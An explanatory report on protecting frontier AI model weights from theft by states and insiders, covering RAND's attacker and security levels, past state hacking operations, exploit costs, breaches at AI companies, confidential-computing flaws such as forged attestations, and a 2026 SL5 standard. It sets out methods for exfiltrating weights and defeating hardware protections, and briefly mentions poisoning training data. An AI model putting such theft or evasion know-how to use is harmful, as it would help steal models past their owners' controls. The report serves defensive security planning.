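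RAND combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale on which each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below. Real attackers don't fit this scale so neatly. A rival company might have $50 million and excellent AI engineers but no legal cover for burglary. A small state might have good spies and few hackers. A senior researcher with access to the weights is in OC3, yet starts closer to the weights than most OC4 operations do. RAND recognises this and advises developers to choose the grade that fits best, then adjust their defences where the attacker they fear differs from it. Outsiders who read only that a company defends against OC3 do not learn what adjustments it made.

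RAND also does not show how it arrived at the numbers. It developed the grades in consultation with experts and describes them as thresholds along a continuum. Every budget is a round power of ten, and OC5's $1 billion is a hundred times OC4's $10 million. Protection designed for OC4 offers no assurance against a $100 million operation, but stopping one may take far less than OC5 protection. Some of the most likely budgets fall between the two limits. If a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a state willing to spend a quarter of that on stealing it would be in that range.

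The feasibility scores are estimates from mid-2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: all five attacks specific to AI, password guessing, and tricking employees. They also warned that the scores may be too low overall, since capable states probably use methods that outside experts have never seen. The definitions of the grades should stay accurate longer than the scores, because they describe an attacker's resources rather than what the attacker can achieve with them.

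Finally, most of the analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND says that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Its example of a military takeover would be a domestic operation of this kind. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A developer with data centres abroad could face a similar risk from each host government.

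There is a practical case for leaving out a developer's own government. A company can't easily lock out a government that can search its buildings and arrest its staff, and it may need that government's help against foreign spies. But this omission means OC5, the top of the scale, does not cover every attacker a developer might face.

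## What known state operations reveal about attackers' budgets

Intelligence agencies do not publish what their operations cost, so outsiders can check RAND's attacker budgets only indirectly. Investigators have reconstructed some operations, and a few government budgets have become public through leaks or requests to a legislature. This evidence fits the $10 million OC4 grade fairly well, but there is much less evidence for single operations costing $1 billion.

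### Five operations that came to light

| Operation | Suspected state | Length of the effort | Time undetected | Estimated cost | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | United States and Israel | About five years | About three years | $100 million to $2 billion | OC5 |
| SolarWinds | Russia | At least 15 months | At least 15 months | No reliable figure | OC4 or OC5 |
| Triangulation | Disputed | About four years | About four years | No reliable figure | OC4 or OC5 |
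| XZ Utils | Unknown | More than two years | Five weeks after release | No reliable figure | OC3 or OC4 |
| Salt Typhoon | China | Since at least 2021 | About three years | No reliable figure | OC4 |

The grades are rough, because nobody outside these operations knows how many people worked on them.

Stuxnet, a worm that spread by copying itself from machine to machine, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. RAND counts at least four zero-days in it. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the attackers also needed a way to get the worm inside.

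Estimates of Stuxnet's cost vary widely. SecurityWeek cites a Dutch newspaper's report that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told one of the newspaper's sources the worm cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Two prominent malware researchers doubted that figure, and Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, found it hard to take seriously without knowing how it was calculated. IBTimes UK's *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog* gives $100 million for malware of this class. Both estimates place Stuxnet in OC5, since even the lower one is ten times the OC4 limit.

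Ralph Langner, an analyst quoted at length in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013), estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. Someone copying model weights would not need to pay for that, since copying causes no damage to disguise, but they would have to get terabytes of data out.

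SolarWinds is an American company that makes network management software. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that assembles its products and hid an entry point in an update, which about 18,000 customers installed from March 2020. The attackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered them in December, after noticing that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. In those nine months, the attackers could have copied a two-terabyte model more than ten times at one megabyte per second.

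Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company's analysts believed more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds attack. That matches the size of an OC5 team, but it is an outsider's guess. It also averages only about ten engineers for each of the hundred or so organisations that the attackers went on to exploit.

Operation Triangulation infected the iPhones of dozens of senior employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, according to SecurityWeek. The victims did not have to click on anything. The attackers used four zero-days and, as Fixed Intel reports, undocumented features of Apple's chips. Kaspersky found the infections in June 2023, about four years after the campaign began, while monitoring its own Wi-Fi network. Russia's security service blamed the United States, but Kaspersky did not name a culprit.

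XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent its volunteer maintainer useful improvements and eventually became a co-maintainer. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in two versions released in early 2024. It would have given its owner access to many of the world's servers, but Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it within about five weeks after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Most systems had not yet adopted those versions.

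Many researchers suspect a state because the work took patience, but it may have been cheap. Three people working for two and a half years at $100,000 a year each would cost $750,000. That is within the OC3 budget, although the effort lasted far longer than the "several months" in the OC3 definition.

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into telephone companies, including at least nine in the United States. It reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps at some of them. In August 2025, the United States and its allies said in a joint advisory that the group had been active since at least 2021 and had succeeded largely by exploiting publicly known flaws. They had not seen it use a zero-day. A developer that worries only about exotic attacks from states would have missed this one.

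These five are a biased sample, since each failed to stay secret. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported on Fast16, a sabotage tool that is older than Stuxnet and had escaped public notice for more than fifteen years. Most of the five also spread to many organisations, which gave many people a chance to notice them. A theft from one AI developer would give far fewer people that chance.

### What governments spend

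RAND infers the scale of state hacking from four figures, and some of them are much firmer than others.

The count of 231 US operations in 2011 comes from a classified budget that Edward Snowden leaked to *The Washington Post*. The number is reliable, but it is weak evidence about theft. *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, the Daily Herald's reprint of the story, explains that US agencies define an offensive operation as one meant to manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or computers. They put secretly getting into a system to copy its data in a separate category, "exploitation", so stealing a model's weights would probably not have counted as one of the 231.

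The leaked budget is more informative about spying. It describes GENIE, a $652 million project to break into foreign networks and leave implants, which are hidden programs that give the agency control of a machine. The agency expected GENIE to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, which works out at about $7,700 per implant. In 2011 the agency had too few people to exploit all its access, and GENIE's 1,870 staff had made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines they had infected.

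RAND's figures for an OC5 operation are large compared with GENIE. A thousand people on a single target would have been more than half of GENIE's staff, and $1 billion would have funded the entire project for a year and a half. Other agencies could have contributed people, and budgets have grown since. Even so, RAND's figures look more like an upper limit than the size of a typical top-priority operation. GENIE's budget was about $350,000 per staff member, close to the $300,000 used in the previous section to estimate the cost of an OC5 team.

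The Pentagon's $3.7 billion was a budget request, although RAND describes it as an allocation. RAND's source, C4ISRNET's *What's in the $9.6B cyber budget request* (2019), reports the White House's request to Congress for fiscal 2020. The article says the money would support offensive operations, but the military's own summary, Joint Base San Antonio's *$718.3 billion defense budget request focuses on threats*, says "offensive and defensive".

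Later requests are considerably larger:

| Fiscal year | Requested for cyberspace operations | Requested for all cyberspace activities |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.7 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 2026 | $5.4 billion | $15.1 billion |
| 2027 | $7.7 billion | $20.5 billion |

The 2026 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025), and the 2027 figures come from MeriTalk. The operations category includes training, defence and hunting for intruders on allies' networks, so the share meant for breaking into foreign systems is unknown. A $1 billion operation spread over three years would take about 4% of the 2027 operations request each year. The United States could clearly afford that, though finding a thousand suitable specialists might be harder.

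The estimate of North Korea's spending is the weakest of the four figures. RAND puts it at 10% to 20% of the military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million. The percentages come from Kim Heung-Kwang, a former computer science teacher who escaped the country in 2004. In the 2015 BBC story *North Korean hackers 'could kill', warns key defector*, he claimed regular contact with people who knew the military's cyber operations well. He also put the number of hackers at about 6,000. Spending would then be roughly $67,000 to $133,000 per hacker, which seems high for such a poor country.

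The figure of 175,000 Chinese hackers comes from a ratio. In April 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress that China's hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff "by at least 50 to 1" even if those staff worked only on China, according to Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*. At that ratio, 175,000 hackers implies about 3,500 FBI cyber staff. The ratio does not specify who counts as a hacker, and a broad definition could include contractors who never attack a difficult target. The Record's *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'* notes that Wray was also asking for more money at the time. The testimony is good evidence that China's hacking workforce is large, but not that it has 175,000 people capable of an OC4 operation.

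### The cost of one more attack

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Defenders sometimes estimate an attack's cost from the price of the exploit it needs. RAND warns that this is misleading when the attacker is a state, because a state can use the same exploit many times.

If an exploit costs $5 million and an agency uses it in 20 operations, the exploit costs $250,000 per operation. That is well within a budget of $1 million, but a defender who looks only at the $5 million would conclude that the attack is beyond any group with that budget. A criminal gang usually can't pay $5 million up front, but a spyware company can. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an analysis of the exploit market, describes such companies spreading the cost of one set of exploits over many customers.

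How many times an agency can use an exploit depends partly on the defenders. If each operation has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit, and exposure makes it worthless, the agency can use it 20 times on average. If better monitoring raises that chance to 50%, the average falls to two uses and the cost per use rises to $2.5 million. Monitoring can therefore make attacks more expensive even when it detects them too late to prevent a theft.

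An exploit can still be useful after it is exposed. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026) reports that Kaspersky found an updated version of a Triangulation exploit in Coruna, a newer set of iPhone exploits. Kaspersky's Boris Larin called Coruna a "continuously maintained evolution" of the original framework. According to Fixed Intel, its users have included criminals stealing cryptocurrency. Apple had fixed the flaws, but phones without the fixes remained vulnerable.

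Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) similarly argues that an exploit works as well after its flaw becomes public as it did before, if the manufacturer never fixes the flaw in the version a target uses. Only the risk to the attacker changes, and buyers now have to weigh that risk much earlier in an exploit's life.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND report based on more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, is the best-known study of how long zero-days stay secret. According to a summary in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, exploits lasted seven years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Other people discovered almost 6% of a given stockpile of zero-days within a year.

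At that rate, if an agency held 100 zero-days, about 94 would still be secret a year later. The data are old, though, and came from a private stockpile that may not resemble a government's. AI tools that search software for flaws have probably shortened the time that zero-days stay secret.

Exploit prices are no easier to estimate. RAND's range for a single zero-day goes up to $2.5 million, and *What Is a Bug Worth?* cites a Russian broker, Operation Zero, that advertised up to $20 million. It contrasts that offer with what the broker paid Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, who sold it at least eight stolen exploits for about $162,000 each. Williams was probably in a poor position to bargain, so the price is weak evidence of what the exploits cost to develop. But the sale shows that a state can sometimes buy another country's tools for much less than they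 would cost to build.

States also differ in how they acquire and use exploits. *Crash exploit and burn*, an Atlantic Council report (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), reports that the United States prefers expensive exploits that are highly accurate and stealthy, while China contracts the work out more widely and keeps using exploits after the vendor has fixed the flaw. The two countries could therefore spend very different amounts to break into the same company.

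Exploits may account for only a small part of an attacker's spending. The National Security Agency, which ran GENIE, designed most of its own implants. In 2013 it set aside $25.1 million, less than 4% of GENIE's budget, to buy software flaws from private vendors. The Council on Foreign Relations says that mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still rely mainly on known exploits. The number of skilled people an attacker can spare is probably a better guide to its strength than the price of any exploit.

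### Why rankings of cyber power do not give a threshold

Two well-known projects compare countries' cyber power. The *National Cyber Power Index* (2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center, scored 30 countries on eight objectives, including surveillance, defence, commerce and influence over international norms. The scores combine a country's capabilities with its apparent intent to use them. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, assessed 15 countries in seven categories, such as strategy, intelligence, resilience and offensive capability. It sorted them into three tiers and put only the United States in the top one.

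Neither project was meant to estimate what a country could do to a particular company. A country can gain points for good regulation or a strong technology industry, which do little to help it steal a model. The institute put North Korea in its bottom tier, yet the FBI says North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Rankings are also relative. If every country became twice as good at hacking, the order would stay the same even though AI developers would be easier to steal from. An attacker threshold therefore has to describe an absolute level of skill and effort that defenders can test against.

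*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) does give an absolute figure. It grades people who might misuse a downloadable AI model, and its tier for state and near-state finances starts above $10 million, where RAND's OC4 budget ends. One example in that tier is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose nerve gas programme cost about $69 million in today's money. A private group can evidently raise more than an OC4 budget, but it would still lack the state resources that RAND includes in OC4.

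### Known thefts from AI companies

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, by a state or anyone else, and none appears to have come to light since. Attackers have stolen other things from AI companies, usually by simple means.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum. *The New York Times*, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, a judgement outsiders cannot check. The delay of more than a year before the public learned of the breach is a reason to be cautious about the apparent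 absence of weight thefts, since a company may know of a breach and not disclose it.

The clearest case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. Ding pasted the material into a note-taking app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

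Under US law, a theft can be economic espionage even if no foreign government ordered it, as long as the thief intended or knew that it would benefit one. The Ding case therefore does not establish that a state planned the theft. In RAND's terms, Ding was an OC3 insider, and the theft needed almost no budget. His method was practical for copying designs and know-how but would not have worked for terabytes of weights.

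States break into companies that build AI. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and Microsoft disclosed one such breach in January 2024, by the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds operation. Although the group was capable of that operation, it got in with a technique that a hobbyist could try, guessing the password of an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. It then used the account to reach the email of senior staff.

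*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the company's Mythos Preview model before it intended. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. Being able to send requests to a model is much less than having its weights, but a state could also get in through a contractor.

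Chinese developers would be expected to produce good models with or without stolen American weights, so their progress is not evidence of undetected theft. They can learn from published research and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, said that American AI companies are vulnerable to break-ins and insiders, but also that Chinese researchers are genuinely innovative.

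## What RAND says it takes to stop a state

RAND describes a security level that should stop each of its five grades of attacking operation. SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and a developer can meet much of it by using modern cloud services and requiring a second proof of identity at login. SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and mainly requires following standard industry practice everywhere. SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

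RAND words its definition of SL5, the highest security level, more cautiously than its definition of SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state agencies, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The SL5 definition only requires that a claim of success be believable, so a developer could meet it and still lose its weights to the first OC5 operation it faced. RAND doesn't explain the change in wording, but caution makes sense here because states run few such operations and almost never reveal the results.

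### What each level adds

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Reviewed software, capped output or an isolated room | Special-purpose hardware at every outside connection | An isolated network, or a sealed device that cannot release the weights |
| Equipment | Reputable suppliers | Audited source code | Built in-house or recommended by highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies |
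| People with access | Extensive screening every six months | Checks like those for nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works alone |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | A dedicated team also hunts for zero-days |
| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

At SL3 the main worry is an insider, or an outsider using an insider's login. Nobody may read the weights file directly, not even a researcher who works with the model every day. RAND suggests three ways for researchers to work without that access:

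- They use only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes in text and returns text.
- They run any code they like on a server that can send out very little data.
- They work freely in a room with no network connection, and no electronic devices go in or out.

The review has to be careful because a thief can copy the whole model with a function that looks up a single weight, by calling it a trillion times. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to adapt them or use them only in the isolated room.

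SL3 also requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, much like the double approval in NIST's SP 800-172. SL4 adds a wait of about 24 hours before a change takes effect. Without the wait, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose and approve a change while the employees were asleep.

At SL4 the attacker may have many zero-days, so any piece of software could fail. RAND therefore stops relying on software and general-purpose computers at the most critical points. Every connection to the outside runs through a simple chip that can pass on requests and answers but cannot run other programs, so an intruder cannot install anything on it. Hardware audits are meant to catch tampering like the Soviet Union's on the embassy typewriters. The largest gaps in 2024 were network cards and the AI chips themselves.

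Under SL4, people with direct access to the weights also go through a vetting programme modelled on the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. The developer vets its investors too, because a state that cannot recruit an engineer may be able to buy influence over the company.

SL5 mostly cuts connections. Training and research take place on a network with no link to the outside world. Data leaves only on small disks or similar media, each able to hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and several people must approve each transfer. This stops ordinary remote break-ins, so the remaining measures deal with people, equipment and side channels:

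- Calculations take the same time whatever the weights are, so their timing reveals nothing about the weights.
- Engineers prove mathematically that the most critical hardware does what its design specifies.
- Staff inspect every device about once a week for drill holes, hidden transmitters and swapped cables.
- Bodyguards protect senior officials and people with sensitive access, who might otherwise face threats or extortion.
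- Nobody can recover a lost encryption key, because an attacker could abuse any recovery system.

These rules apply even during an outage, so customers have to wait if the fastest repair would require plugging an outside device into the isolated network.

### How slowly two terabytes can leave

A thief who has reached two terabytes of weights and can send out 100 megabytes a second needs about five and a half hours to copy them out, so the theft could happen overnight while the staff are away. A cap of one megabyte a second would increase the time to the 23 days mentioned earlier.

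RAND's suggested limits are far stricter. The table also shows the time for a compressed (quantised) copy. A model may still work well with four bits per weight, and a trillion weights would then take up only 500 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (2 TB) | Compressed copy (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 MB a second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 50 GB a month (SL5, isolated network) | 3.3 years | 10 months |
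| 5% of the weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 KB an hour (SL3, one research server) | 570 years | 140 years |

The SL4 limit applies to network cables that transmit all day, and the developer enforces it in hardware so an intruder cannot switch it off. The SL5 limit looks looser, but it applies to data that people have reviewed and carried out by hand.

An attacker may not need to steal even the whole compressed model. Many large models consist of separate parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It advises developers to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

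One of RAND's own SL3 examples does not meet this advice. RAND suggests capping total output at 1% of the weights a year, which is 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. But it also suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. A state that had infected all 50 researchers' computers could steal the compressed copy in ten months, while a single dishonest researcher would need about 42 years.

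The SL4 limit is far too low for a data centre that serves the public. Five percent of two terabytes a year is about 3.2 kilobytes a second, or roughly 800 tokens of text. Giving each server its own allowance would let the developer serve more customers, but a thief could then take a different piece of the model from each server. With 1,000 servers, the thief could take the full two terabytes in about a week. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

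These limits don't stop a thief from walking out with a drive, so SL4 also bans phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines.

### Eight layers and one administrator

RAND calls a layer of defence independent if it should hold even when every other defence has failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. The number of layers rises with the number of zero-days and other surprises the attacker is likely to have.

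RAND gives no failure rates, but suppose for illustration that each layer has a 50% chance of failing against a particular attacker. The attacker would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6%, and eight layers 0.4% (0.5 to the power of 8). Eight such layers would therefore stop the attacker more often than a single defence that works 99% of the time.

This is true only if the layers fail independently. If four of the eight use software from the same supplier, and the attacker has a 50% chance of planting a flaw in it that opens all four, those four count as one layer. The attacker then faces five obstacles instead of eight and gets through 3% of the time, eight times as often as before.

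A single administrator account that controls all eight layers is worse. If the attacker has a 10% chance of capturing it, the chance of a breach is at least 10%, and eight more layers under the same account would barely change that. Dividing the administrator's powers among several people would help more.

A shared account breaks RAND's definition, but other shared weaknesses are harder to see. If a developer's code store, network and data centre doors all rely on the same login service, they are not independent, even if a different team runs each one. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's suppliers and gained access to 366 companies.

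RAND's lists contain a similar tension. SL1 calls for single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many systems, because fewer ways of logging in give attackers fewer targets. Every higher level includes SL1's measures, so a developer aiming for SL5 would have to use single sign-on for ordinary office systems but keep it away from the layers around the weights.

### What the experts could not agree on

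The experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

SL5 is not worth building if SL3 already stops everyone, or if nothing hinders an OC5 operation. The case for building it depends on a middle view, that strong defences make even the best-funded theft slower, more expensive or more likely to fail. The National Security Agency's staff shortage, described in the previous section, gives that view some support, because it shows that even a leading agency has to choose where to direct its effort.

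The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, at most 50 use the isolated room, and at most 20 make copies.

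The more people have access to a model, the more likely it is that one of them will help a thief. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so, the annual chance that at least one does is 2% for 20 people, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. But the risk also depends on what each person can do. A thousand people who can only send the model questions may be less dangerous than 20 who can copy it. RAND makes a similar point in saying that better interfaces can reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

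RAND reports "heated debate" over limits on output. Supporters considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while critics considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. The calculations above suggest that the answer depends on how the copy of the model is used. A research server can work with a tight limit because researchers mostly need to see results, which are small. A public service needs a limit loose enough to let it send text to customers all day.

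There was also no agreement on which measures improve security the most, so a developer that can implement only half of the SL4 list gets little help in choosing which half. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND does not report who held which view, so readers cannot tell whether the objections came mainly from people at AI companies, who would have to work under the restrictions.

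The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of confidential computing and of good basic security systems, which let a security team see and control what happens on its network.

### Why SL5 was out of reach in 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." The difficulty is in letting customers use a model, which requires it to receive requests and send answers. RAND judged that ordinary products and standard practice could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A developer could still train and study a model on an isolated network, which governments already use to keep secrets.

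RAND proposed a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules are tamper-resistant boxes that hold small secrets, such as the keys that prove a website is genuine. They use the keys on request but never reveal them. RAND wanted a version that would hold a whole model, answer requests and allow limited further training, but have no function for releasing the weights, so that even the staff who run the service could not copy them.

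RAND knew of no such device, and many questions about it remained open:

- How would many boxes share a model too large for any one of them?
- Could the developer copy the weights from one box to another when demand rose?
- How much further training could the box allow before the results gave away the weights?

RAND asked for a casing that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, but that standard has only four levels. RAND also advised developers to get guidance from national security agencies, and expected them to need those agencies' help to reach SL5. SecurityWeek reported at the time that some of the measures could take five years, or until about 2029.

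Confidential computing was the closest thing on the market. Data is usually encrypted in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt it to use it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware also produces a signed report, called an attestation, of what software is running there. A developer can check this report before sending the key that decrypts its weights.

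RAND included this in SL4 "when available" and set three conditions. The protected area must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must never leave the area, and the area must run only audited code that outputs only the model's answers. A developer can meet the second and third conditions itself, but it has to buy hardware that meets the first, and in 2024 no AI chip did.

### What has changed in confidential computing

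The slowdown from this protection has fallen to a level that a developer could accept. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with protection on and off, using one server with eight NVIDIA AI chips. Running a model was about 1% to 3% slower with the right settings, but could be 30% to 40% slower with standard settings, which may explain why some operators leave the protection off. Training was 10% to 13% slower, which might add more than $50 million to the cost of a $500 million training run. The test did not cover traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on.

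The protection also covers more of the machine. NVIDIA's H100, which came out before RAND's report, was the first commercial AI chip with confidential computing, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) it left the links between chips unprotected. Those links matter because a frontier model is too large for one chip. NVIDIA removed encryption from them in one of its multi-chip modes to improve performance. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts them. NVIDIA says the current generation, Vera Rubin, has a single protected area that spans a rack of 72 AI chips and the processors that control them, and that the rack is in full production. The company's previous server processor had no confidential computing.

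Developers are also interested in confidential computing. Anthropic has published a white paper on designing a service that uses it to protect both customers' data and a model's weights.

Two papers disagree about whether the newer Blackwell chips encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says they do. The more recent *CloakLM* says they only control which programs may read the memory and leave the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation. Neither paper probed a chip to check. If *CloakLM* is right, someone who could tap the memory directly would get the weights without a key.

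That would be difficult because the memory sits inside the same package as the chip, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes that opening the package is likely to destroy it. The paper also notes that NVIDIA's design is not meant to stop such attacks. The difficulty probably rules out an amateur, but an OC5 team could practise on as many chips as it could buy.

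Physical attacks on the main processor turned out to be much easier. NVIDIA's protection works only together with the protection in the main processor, which controls the AI chips and is usually made by Intel or AMD. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the processor's protection with less than $1,000 of mostly second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

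The researchers placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so they could build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise repeats. By watching the processor sign one report, they worked out a secret key that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine.

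With that key, they could forge an attestation for any computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another machine as their own, and ran AI software with no protection while appearing to be fully protected. Stealing one key therefore defeated both Intel's protection and NVIDIA's, which appear to be separate layers. A developer that relied on attestation alone could send its weights to a machine that the attacker controlled. The attacker could take the key from a server it had bought, without entering the developer's data centre.

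Developers can limit this by keeping a list of their own processors and sending keys only to those, one of the defences that Chuang and colleagues suggest. The attacker then has to tamper with a machine on the list, so guards and inspections are again essential, even though confidential computing is meant to reduce the need to trust people with access to the building.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix the problem in current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that its product isn't meant to stop physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. A software update could not change how the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that Intel once sold a version for personal computers that resisted this kind of attack, but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

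Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret of an older AMD server processor, from which the chip derives the keys that prove it is genuine. The closed design of AI chips makes it harder to find such flaws before an attacker does. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of NVIDIA's system from patents and intercepted messages between its parts. Outside auditors of the kind RAND wants at SL4 would face the same obstacle unless NVIDIA showed them its designs.

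Confidential computing is now fast and broad enough to use, and it makes theft harder for a remote intruder or a dishonest cloud provider. But it does not meet the first of RAND's SL4 conditions, resistance to physical attacks. The sealed device RAND wanted for SL5 does not exist. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still described it as a proposal and ranked its development eighth in importance on their agenda. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* takes a different approach and concludes that developers can use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models, provided they accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter.

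## Two 2026 designs for the highest level: the SL5 standard and RAND's secure data centre

In 2026 two groups published designs for SL5, the level RAND had thought out of reach two years earlier. The SL5 Task Force drafted a standard for the places where developers train models and do research. RAND designed a data centre almost solely for running a finished model.

### Who wrote the standard and what it protects

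The Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. Thiergart (2025), one of its two leaders, put its size at around 40 people that May in a conference talk, *Security*. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. That month Thiergart and five co-authors published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the Task Force updated in June.

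The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The Task Force notes that being listed does not imply endorsement. Two other people on the list work for Irregular, the security testing firm, which could gain business from a demanding standard.

The assumed attacker is an OC5 operation, as RAND defines it. The Task Force mainly has in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. It expects such a developer to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make it easier to take the model off the internet.

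Besides weights, the standard protects research and software, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the answers that come out (which an attacker could use for distillation). It covers sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart argues that sabotage will matter more if China catches up, because a rival with equally good models has little need to steal them. If AI research is speeding itself up by then, a developer that loses a few weeks to sabotage might never regain its position. This last point depends on how fast the acceleration is, which Thiergart acknowledges nobody knows.

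The SL5 standard precisely defines the level of attacker to defend against, but it doesn't say how capable a model must be to need that protection. Each developer decides which of its models need it, so a developer could adopt the full standard without applying it to any model.

### How the 43 controls work

The Task Force built the standard on NIST SP 800-53, a large US government catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. One calls for a diverse set of technologies in parts of the system that the organisation chooses. The Task Force chose the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and requires at least two in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

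The draft treats 43 controls in 10 families this way. The largest families are communications protection, with 11 controls, and supply chain risk, with nine. Ten of the 43 controls mostly refer developers to NIST's existing supply chain guide, so they add little new material.

These controls are only part of what SL5 would require. The Task Force began with measures that take years to prepare, such as putting up buildings, getting security features into chips and vetting staff. It plans to add the rest from IL6, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Pentagon's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information.

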